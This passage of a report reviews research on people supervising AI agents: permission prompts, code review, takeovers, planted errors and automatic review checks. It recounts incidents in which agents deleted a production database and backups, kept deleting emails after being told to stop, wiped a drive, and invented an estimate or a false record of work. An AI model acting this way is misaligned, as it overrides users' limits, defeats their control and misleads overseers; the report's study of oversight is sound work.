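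Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment's result but are weaker evidence. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

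### What people refuse in real use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve. The company concludes that many people approve commands reflexively.

The 3% refusal rate is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. A low rate could come from people who read every command and find nothing wrong, or from people who read none. If one command in 2,000 were harmful, a user with perfect judgement would refuse 0.05% of prompts, so people who refuse 3% would be refusing far more than safety requires. Presumably most of these refusals have nothing to do with danger. The user may want a different approach, or want to run the command themselves.

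The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A plan involves many choices about which reasonable people can differ, so there is more to reject even when nothing in it is dangerous. Still, the 39% shows that people who use agents often push back when they have a whole proposal in front of them and the decision is about what they want.

The people who still see permission prompts are also unrepresentative of users in general. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Users who find the prompts tiresome can get rid of most of them, and if the most impatient have already done so, the rest may be somewhat more attentive than the average user.

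### Reviewing code that looks fine

People have more time when they review finished work. In the experiment that tests this most directly, they did better than Anthropic's testers but still missed most of the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the supplied tests fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the tests. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

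People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They were reviewing the agent's work rather than watching it happen, so they could take as long as they liked, and they could also question the agent.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required tests in some way, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five of the 35 cases, people had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

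Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed the defect. They rated how sure they were that the final code met every requirement, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Better tools may not solve this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studies how people search an agent's log for errors, and Hossain and colleagues cite a finding from this research that a display which helped people find errors faster also increased their false confidence.

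Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether people dealt with the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have helped people catch the defects they missed.

People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A visible failure may make people more watchful, and a single success may be enough to relax them again. This would fit Parasuraman's finding that people check automation more when its reliability keeps changing than when it is steady.

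But the second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to catch than others. Participants caught 75% of the refund defects and 8% of those in another task. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after they corrected for the difficulty of each task, but they still call it only suggestive. Across all sessions, people caught about four in ten silent defects, whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure.

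If the effect is real, people may miss more mistakes after a long run without failures. Some of the agent's tests failed early on, which might have made the developer read more closely for a while, but by the fourteenth minute dozens of steps had gone well. However, a step in a feed is much smaller than a whole programming task, and nobody has measured how many good steps it takes for the effect of a failure to wear off.

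Participants in this experiment also caught more silent defects as the session went on, 28% in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, which is the opposite of what Anthropic found. They checked about as often in the second half but were better at recognising what their checks revealed. Between the two halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and several learned that code they had trusted was wrong. One participant said this made them think there might be a trap in the questions.

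Practice and feedback may each explain part of the improvement. Feedback also slowed the decline in two of Robison's three vigilance experiments. Either way, performance doesn't have to fall just because a session goes on. Dissanayake's participants saw faulty code in four of six tasks and then found out what they had missed. Ordinary work with an agent is usually more like Anthropic's experiment, where testers saw many prompts in a row with nothing wrong and had no reason to think they were missing anything.

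### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to watching a feed, reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they might not want, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that operates web pages by clicking and typing, on the other eight.

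Participants watched recordings of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and the web page in another. They could pause the video at any time. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. Using recordings removed the usual waiting but gave participants more control over the pace than someone watching a live agent has.

People supervising Operator avoided ten of the 16 manipulations more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. The agent may account for most of this improvement. In earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five. People supervising it had success rates of 91% to 100% on those 11, but did much worse on the five where it asked.

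| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading question about data sharing | 46% | 82% |
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from roughly a dozen people, so any single difference is unreliable. But the two largest gains from supervision came when the agent stopped to ask, which suggests that handing a decision back to a person can help. Even so, supervisors fell for three of these five manipulations at least half the time. The improvements often came from general caution. Many participants stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a manipulation they had never noticed.

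Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Working out what the agent was doing left participants less time to look at the website.

People also tended to look only where the agent looked, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Several focused on the product the agent had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, supervisors said no 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people working alone. With about 176 answers in each condition, that gap could easily be chance, so the participants' descriptions of what they had overlooked are better evidence of tunnelling.

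A coding agent's feed shows the files the agent opened and the commands it ran, but not a file it should have opened but didn't. Someone who follows every step can therefore still miss an error of omission.

The experiment can't show whether supervision got worse with time. Sessions lasted about an hour, but the researchers varied the order of the tasks to cancel out fatigue and didn't report how people did early and late. Participants also never had to wait through a long stretch in which nothing happened. None of the experiments described here combined Tang's task with Mackworth's question by having people watch a live agent for an hour or more, planting a few errors at random moments, and counting needless interruptions.

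### Which failures people expect to notice

In place of such measurements, there are some figures on what users think they would notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 23 kinds of agent failure from Reddit posts and described them to 73 experienced users in short written scenarios. Each user rated how serious five of the failures were and how easy they would be to spot.

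People generally expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). Getting around a security control was among the worst on both counts, as was taking a drastic step without asking, which is close to what the developer's agent did. Users rated unnecessary requests for permission as much less serious.

These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, not measurements of what people detect. The two ratings may also have influenced each other, since a failure can seem more serious because it might go unnoticed. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to spot than users who hadn't but thought it plausible. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experiencing a failure makes it seem less alarming. Another reason to be careful with the ratings is that people can only report having experienced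 the failures they noticed. For example, a developer who never found out that their agent had deleted the wrong customer records would say it had never happened to them.

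## Whether watching prepares a user to take over from an agent

If the developer in the example run stops the agent just after the deletion, the recovery time depends largely on how well they understand what the agent was doing.

### The steps of a takeover

Taking over from an agent involves six steps, though some may overlap. The table compares them with the steps a driver takes when their automated car is heading towards a broken-down vehicle.

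| Step | Driver | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears a takeover request or sees the hazard | Usually has to spot the problem unprompted |
| Stop | Has to brake or steer while the car keeps moving | Interrupts the agent, which normally halts |
| Reconstruct | Looks at the road | Works out what the agent did over many steps |
| Diagnose | Rarely needs to know why the car failed | Needs the cause to avoid a repeat |
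| Undo or repair | Has nothing to undo after avoiding a collision | Restores data and reverses edits, if possible |
| Continue | Drives on | Finishes the job by hand or instructs the agent again |

A developer has more time to take over than a driver, who may have only seconds, but has far more to find out. The driver can see most of what they need to know. The developer's steps also depend on each other. If the developer restores the rows without learning why the agent used the live address, the agent may delete them again.

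Other activity continues after the developer stops the agent. If customers keep placing orders, restoring last night's backup would bring back the deleted rows but erase today's orders. The longer the developer takes to understand the problem, the more new data they have to preserve.

### What people could see, stop and undo

Reports of real failures show how each step can go wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public collections of AI failures. Its broad definition of agents includes chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 incidents, a person was involved in everything the system did. In the other 242, which the paper calls high-autonomy, the agent took the lead.

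They identified 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several. Six bear directly on a takeover.

| Failure | All incidents (695) | High-autonomy incidents (242) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| The user couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
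| The problem was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| Those affected couldn't undo the action or get it put right | 42 | 20 |

In 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others, the problem was visible but people had no real chance to stop it. In one case, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed it to delete production data. Someone watching would have had only seconds to act, and could not have known from the token's stated purpose that the agent could use it to delete the database.

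In another case, a user noticed the problem but could not stop the agent in time. An alignment director at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw begin deleting emails from the director's inbox and used a phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued. By the time the director reached a computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Some damage cannot be repaired, however well the user understands it. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what it could do with a booking system, and could not restore their place.

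Other errors come to light long after the run. An agent made by Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. A developer repairing one of them could no longer have stopped the run, and would probably have remembered little of watching it.

These counts can't show how often takeovers fail, because the collections record failures that became public, not errors that someone caught in time. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed about 230 incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of failure types is more reliable than the counts.

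Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends critically on how a company or user sets up the agent, not only on the underlying model. The cases make this plausible, but they don't compare the same model on the same task under different settings. They show that watching can't make up for a stop command that fails or a backup that no longer exists.

### What people take in during a run

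People who are present while an agent works may still learn little from it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers at a company in the Philippines, with under one year to over ten years of experience. Each used Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that copied data between Excel files. They reviewed the agent's plan, let it carry out the work, and then answered questions without looking back at the code.

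The engineers were most attentive during planning, when they checked the files and answered the agent's questions. Their attention dropped while the agent wrote and ran the code, and two looked around the room until the agent produced a result or asked a question. Afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the script had, and only two could summarise what the first function did.

A study of four people can show that this happens, but not how common it is. Even if half of all engineers could remember the number of functions, all four people in a random group would get it wrong about one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group, and people who write a script themselves may not remember the number either. Forgetting it matters little in a takeover, since anyone can count the functions in seconds, but not knowing what the first function does is a more serious handicap.

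The drop in attention also does not show a vigilance decrement. The engineers had less reason to attend while the agent wrote the code, because it needed much less of their help than it had during planning. The engineer whose remark gave the paper its title also noticed that the output was inconsistent and had the agent correct it. Checking a result can reveal an error that a person would miss by half-reading the feed.

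The students in the EEG experiment by Schutz and colleagues also concentrated on results. Between prompts, they read code about a third of the time with the agent and about two-thirds of the time with the chat assistant. They looked at the running application 83% of the time with the agent and 47% with the chat assistant. Trying the application can reveal a broken button, but someone who then has to fix it by hand may be reading the code for the first time.

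### Returning to a run

Many people leave an agent to work and come back later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies by Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps as text and screenshots.

In one study, people ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, not counting those that ran out of time or hit technical errors. Most of the wrong answers were on the aquarium task, where the agent made up an estimate in six attempts because it couldn't find the youth price. Three people noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

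The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one after the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. This is a small piece of evidence that people can catch a hidden assumption by watching live, but it also shows that catching one depends a lot on luck when they have several tasks running.

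People found the record long and repetitive when they came back to it. One said that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back". The record could also be wrong. In one pizza order, it listed three items as added when the basket held only two, and the participant believed it.

Research on interrupted work helps explain why returning to a task is difficult. In the early 2000s, the psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton argued that people find a goal harder to recall after setting it aside, and that cues in their surroundings help them remember it. Researchers often measure the effect of an interruption by resumption lag, the time a person takes to make their first move after returning. In many of these experiments, the task doesn't change during the interruption. An agent keeps working in the meantime, so a returning user who remembers the original request knows what the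 result should be but not what has happened since.

In a second study, Microsoft's researchers tried three ways of summarising a finished run. People rejected 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is unreliable. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A live feed mostly shows process, so someone who watches a sensible-looking search may also trust its result too much.

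The third study compared the original display with a redesigned one that combined the checklist with the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, as if they were returning to tasks they had started. The last column gives Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

| Measure | Original display | Redesigned display | g |
|---|---|---|---|
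| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With the redesigned display, people made 37 correct judgements out of 48, up from 35. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers. The redesign therefore helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more.

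With only 12 people, all three effects are uncertain. For time, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no improvement. The rise in misplaced confidence is a little clearer, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The display may have caused this rise by repeating the agent's mistakes, since the checklist showed a green tick even if the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement.

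### Debugging and extending delegated code

Once people have found the problem, they may have to work on code they didn't write. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how much harder this is than working on their own code. Thirty-five students, academics and developers wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third program. The researchers then planted errors in all three and asked the participants to find them.

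| | Wrote the code | Used the chat assistant | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

People who had used the assistant were much closer to people who had written the code themselves than to people new to the code. For these small programs, the assistant cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, while the later search for errors took only 30 seconds longer.

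Taking over from an agent would probably be harder. These participants wrote prompts, fitted the answers into a program and had to correct it until it passed the researchers' tests. They had also seen a correct version before the researchers changed it, and they reported relying on their memory of it for 59% of the errors they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the assistant's. When an agent makes the mistake itself, there may be no correct version to remember.

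In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code without seeing all of it, and added new features with only the chatbot to help.

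The agent group built more complete games but understood their code less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did only slightly better at adding features, even though they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how complete each student's first version was, the agent group did worse than the chatbot group. That adjustment is open to question because the agent had affected that completeness, but the finding about understanding doesn't depend on it.

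The seven students who reviewed the agent's changes carefully, accepting them file by file, answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt answered 62% correctly. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, which may explain part of the gap. They still scored below the chatbot group's average, which fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people understand less when they follow a system's choices than when they make the choices themselves.

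Delegating can also leave people with less general knowledge to use when they later take over. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library and let half of them use an AI chat assistant. On a test afterwards without AI, the assistant group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The largest gap was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

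Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions to understand it averaged 86%. The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require less thought about what to ask, but they did not test this.

Not every experiment finds a loss. In one with 211 participants, by Contractor and Reyes and described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among participants who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use the assistant. The experiments suggest that people keep more of their ability to take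 over when they work through the material, whether by writing code, asking questions about it or fixing errors. People watching a feed can choose to do this, but watching doesn't require it.

### Live watching compared with reading the record

None of the studies cited here compares people who watched a run live with people who read its record afterwards. Microsoft's participants either ran several tasks at once or judged finished runs. Participants in Oertel's study and in Shen and Tamkin's used chat assistants, and those in Balepur's differed in how much code they wrote, not in whether they watched. Any answer to whether watching prepares a person to take over is therefore an inference.

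Watching should help most with reconstruction. Someone who saw the agent open the settings file knows there are two addresses and roughly where to look for them, while someone starting from the record has to search for them. Watching probably helps less with diagnosis, which requires connecting steps that may have seemed unrelated at the time. A person reading the record has an advantage in diagnosis because they already know something went wrong and can work backwards from it, but neither person can recover data that no longer exists.

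A direct test would give three groups the same failed run. One would watch it live, one would read the record afterward, and one would do part of the work themselves. The researchers would measure how long each group took to find the cause and how much damage was left after the repair. They would also have to count the time spent watching. Suppose that watching a twenty-minute run saves ten minutes of working out what happened when the agent fails, and that one run in 50 fails. A developer would watch for 1,000 minutes, on average, to save ten. Watching every run to prepare for a takeover would be worthwhile only if those ten minutes were exceptionally valuable, for example because customers couldn't use the system until the developer repaired it.

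## Ways to keep a watcher ready, or to rely on watching less

Employers and designers can help people watch agents better, or arrange the work so that less depends on watching. Most of these measures come from other jobs, and researchers have tried few of them on people who oversee agents. Each helps with only some of the problems. A rest can restore attention, for example, but it won't help a developer who doesn't know which of two database addresses is the live one.

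### Breaks, shifts and rotation

Breaks are the obvious remedy for the vigilance decrement, since Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. Very short breaks may not be enough, because in Robison's experiments ten-second pauses did not prevent a decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose enforcing breaks for people who oversee agents, rotating them between tasks or between working with and without AI, and dividing long or high-stakes runs into shifts. They did not test these measures with agents.

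Breaks are easier to arrange with an agent than with a radar screen, because a user can pause the agent and lose only time, while someone else has to cover the screen. Shifts take more time because each new watcher has to learn what has happened so far. The plant operators Bainbridge described sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early for this reason. If a new watcher needs 15 minutes to catch up, a half-hour shift takes 45 minutes of someone's time. Anyone who took over the developer's run after the third minute would also have missed the settings file with the two addresses.

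Rest does little about the rarity of harmful actions. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so even if tiredness caused all of the later decline, perfect rest would only restore that rate. Most agent turns also end within two minutes. Scheduled breaks therefore matter mainly for the few very long runs and for people who approve prompts all afternoon.

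### Planted errors

Airports deal with rare targets by adding fake ones. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners see more targets and get feedback they would otherwise rarely receive, and their employer can measure their hit rate. The method should make people readier to report a threat, which is also its main drawback. When Wolfe's group gave searchers bursts of frequent targets with feedback, detection improved but false alarms rose.

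Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a similar idea on DiagnosUs, a working platform where people compete for prize money by labelling medical images. 290 of them looked for blasts, which are cancerous white blood cells. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were test images, and people saw the right answer after each one. Blasts appeared in 20% of the test images for some people and 50% for others.

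When 20% of the test images showed blasts, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When 50% of the test images showed blasts, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which is consistent with a more lenient criterion for calling a cell a blast. The extra test blasts also raised the share of blasts among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

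Planting enough errors for agent users would give them many more commands to check. If one real command in 2,000 is harmful, making one prompt in every 50 a fake dangerous command raises the share of dangerous ones to about 2%. Reaching the 20% that Epping's labellers saw would take 25 fake commands for every 100 real ones, and the labellers still missed over a third of the blasts at that rate. Users might also start to assume that real dangers are tests.

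The method suits some kinds of oversight better than others. At a permission prompt, software can display a fake command without running it, as in Anthropic's experiment. In a review, someone has to remove every planted defect that the reviewer misses. In a live feed, a fake command would mislead the watcher about the state of the run, which they need to understand if they have to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted errors as a sign that someone needs a break, a different task or retraining. A few planted errors would be a poor basis for that decision, because someone who catches five out of ten could have a true hit rate between about 19% and 81%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

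None of the agent studies described here planted errors regularly to keep people alert. The closest example is the feedback Dissanayake and colleagues gave halfway through their coding experiment, which may have helped participants catch more silent defects in the second half.

Adding reviewers is another possible remedy for missed errors, but it can backfire. Epping and colleagues reanalysed laboratory data in which blasts made up 10% of the images. Students missed 51% of them on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three people independently has a chance p of catching a problem, the chance that at least two of them catch it is

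p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three people review each command independently and a majority must refuse it to stop it, they will stop fewer dangerous commands than one person would whenever each person's chance of refusing one is below half. At the 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, a majority of three would stop only 5% of dangerous commands. Letting any one of the three stop a command would raise the figure to just over 35%. But if each person also refused 3% of harmless commands, the three together would refuse almost 9%. Real groups would probably gain less from the extra reviewers, because people who have seen the same long series of harmless commands tend to make the same mistakes.

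### Checking that someone is watching

Many partially automated cars use a camera to check that the driver's eyes are on the road, or a sensor to check for hands on the wheel. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a similar feature for Operator, its web-browsing agent. This "watch mode" required users to supervise the agent closely on sensitive sites such as email and financial services. In May, OpenAI (2025) listed it among the safeguards against the agent's mistakes.

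Watch mode continued when OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent that July. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation while it was working on a sensitive site. OpenAI added that it might revisit this. The company's Atlas browser had a similar check, according to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

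Neither product is still available. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, and *ChatGPT agent* states that the agent is no longer available. OpenAI now directs users to a browser that runs on a remote computer. According to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser can keep working after the user closes their own computer, and it asks for confirmation before actions such as payments. The guide doesn't mention any requirement to watch. OpenAI has in effect replaced watching with approval of consequential actions, though these documents don't explain why.

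The system card reports how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have, but not how often a watching user caught a mistake, so it doesn't show whether watch mode worked. The feature could prevent only one kind of failure, a user walking away or doing something else. It also took away much of the reason for using an agent, since people couldn't get on with other work.

A camera gives better evidence of attention than an open conversation does, but people can look at something without understanding it. In Victor's test-track experiments, drivers crashed into an object they were looking at. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar limit with coding agents, using eye-tracking glasses. Across the whole group, participants made fewer eye movements per minute on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect. But among the 16 people who dealt with one silent defect and missed another,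 most of the eye-tracking differences disappeared, and one reversed. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish the tasks either.

A system that treats inactivity as absence might pause the agent while someone is examining its work. On tasks where participants dealt with the defect, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking.

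Participants' own ratings were a little more useful. They rated the thoroughness of their checking 4.14 out of 5 when they dealt with the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But they gave these ratings after each task, when those who had found the defect had good reason to feel thorough, so the ratings may not work as a warning while there is still time to act.

### Keeping part of the work

People who do part of a task usually recover better when automation fails, although experiments on levels of automation have had conflicting results about which part people should keep. Adaptive automation gives the task back to the person from time to time. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people do an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes partway through an experiment, and these people detected more of the automation's failures afterwards.

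Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested a fixed division of work instead. Twelve pilots flew a simulator, watched lights and gauges for faults, and attacked targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer handled the whole attack. In another, it found and identified the target but left the pilot to release the weapon. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they kept the final decision, although Hancock had expected full automation to leave them more attention for their other tasks.

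The automated trials lasted only six minutes, so they don't show whether the benefit persists. The faster responses were to other faults, not to errors in the attack. Hancock had the computer choose the wrong weapon once in each automated trial, but one error per trial is too few to show reliably whether keeping the final decision helped pilots catch it. The result suggests that a small active role can keep people alert, but not that they will make the final decision well. Anthropic's testers also had the final decision, and they approved most of the dangerous commands.

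Hancock warns that switching control back and forth has drawbacks. A developer who writes every fifth function by hand, for example, has to work out what the agent has changed each time. Making decisions at natural stopping points avoids some of this extra work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. This fits Anthropic's finding that users reject far more plans than permission prompts. However, reviewing the changes together can't prevent harm that happens before the unit is complete.

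They also propose having people write down their own view before they see the agent's. If the developer had noted in advance which database address the agent should use, the wrong one would have been easier to spot. People remember better what they produce themselves (the generation effect), which is a reason to expect this to work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

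An agent's questions can also bring people's attention back when there is something to decide. In the experiment with manipulative websites, the two largest gains from supervision came when Operator stopped to ask. Agents can be fairly good at asking when the type of action is obvious. In the tests OpenAI reports, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in every financial transaction. But an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. The developer's agent could have asked whether to delete duplicates and received a truthful yes, because neither of them had noticed that the address was wrong.

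Regular practice without AI is meant to maintain reviewers' underlying skill, not their knowledge of a particular run. It may help because reviewers seem to need that skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python dealt with 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced programmers with 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and its results don't show that practice sessions would maintain the skill.

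Practice takes working time, so it matters what people practise. Developers may be like the pilots Casner and Schooler studied, who had more trouble keeping track of the overall situation than with the manual work. If so, an afternoon of writing functions may preserve the wrong ability. Recovering from a staged agent failure, as pilots do with engine failures in a simulator, would be closer to what a takeover requires.

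### Automatic checks that call a person

The most dependable way to rely less on watching is to limit what an agent can reach. If the developer had given the agent access only to the test copy, the deletion would have failed whether or not anyone was watching. Limits take effort to set up, and they block some legitimate work. Many companies therefore combine them with an automatic check on actions that go beyond the limits.

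*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OpenAI. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions by coding agents, 9,280 stayed within preset limits and ran without review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for the other 720, but a separate AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and rejecting seven. After the rejections, the coding agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

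Asking people to review fewer actions could improve their judgments as well as save them time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges 25 actions perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer had to judge all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions to the reviewer and allowed the rest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

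Turan assumed the fatigue that produces the simulation's result, so the result isn't evidence about how people behave. About two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and the simulated reviewers were perfect when fresh, which real reviewers aren't. The simulation does show that asking reviewers about every action can be less safe than asking about only some, if attention wears out quickly enough.

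Automatic checks also bring back the problem of rare signals in another form. Suppose a check blocks 90% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. The first rate is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI measured in some of their tests, and the second is what Anthropic found with its staff's ordinary work. The table shows what a person would see if every block produced an alarm.

| Harmful actions | Real alarms per 10,000 actions | False alarms per 10,000 actions | Share of alarms that are real |
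|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.5 | 40 | 10% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.45 | 40 | 1% |

When one action in 2,000 is harmful, a person who judges only the alarms sees real problems about 200 times as often as someone who reads every action. But if agents become safer and the check stays the same, nearly all the alarms will be false, and people will have good reason to expect the next one to be false. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce this problem, but the check would miss more harmful actions.

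Alarms can also become so rare that people lose practice at answering them. Sessions in the SWE-chat logs averaged 111 tool calls. At three questions per 10,000 actions, someone with sessions of that length would get one question about every 30 sessions. That question would be about one of the few cases that neither the agent nor the check could resolve. Bainbridge saw the same problem in industrial plants.

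The person who gets the question may know almost nothing about the run. Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and calls the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then, the agent may have tried several approaches that the user never saw. A useful alarm would include the original request, the blocked action, the reason for blocking it and a list of what the agent has already changed. But even a good summary can mislead. In Microsoft's experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a clearer display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

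People also never hear about the actions a check wrongly allows. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on ambiguous tasks and found more misses than Anthropic had reported. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't detect harmful actions that stay within the preset limits. A check for dangerous actions would probably also allow code that ignores refunds, because writing it poses no immediate danger. Someone still has to review the finished work for errors.

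### Whether to stop watching routine steps

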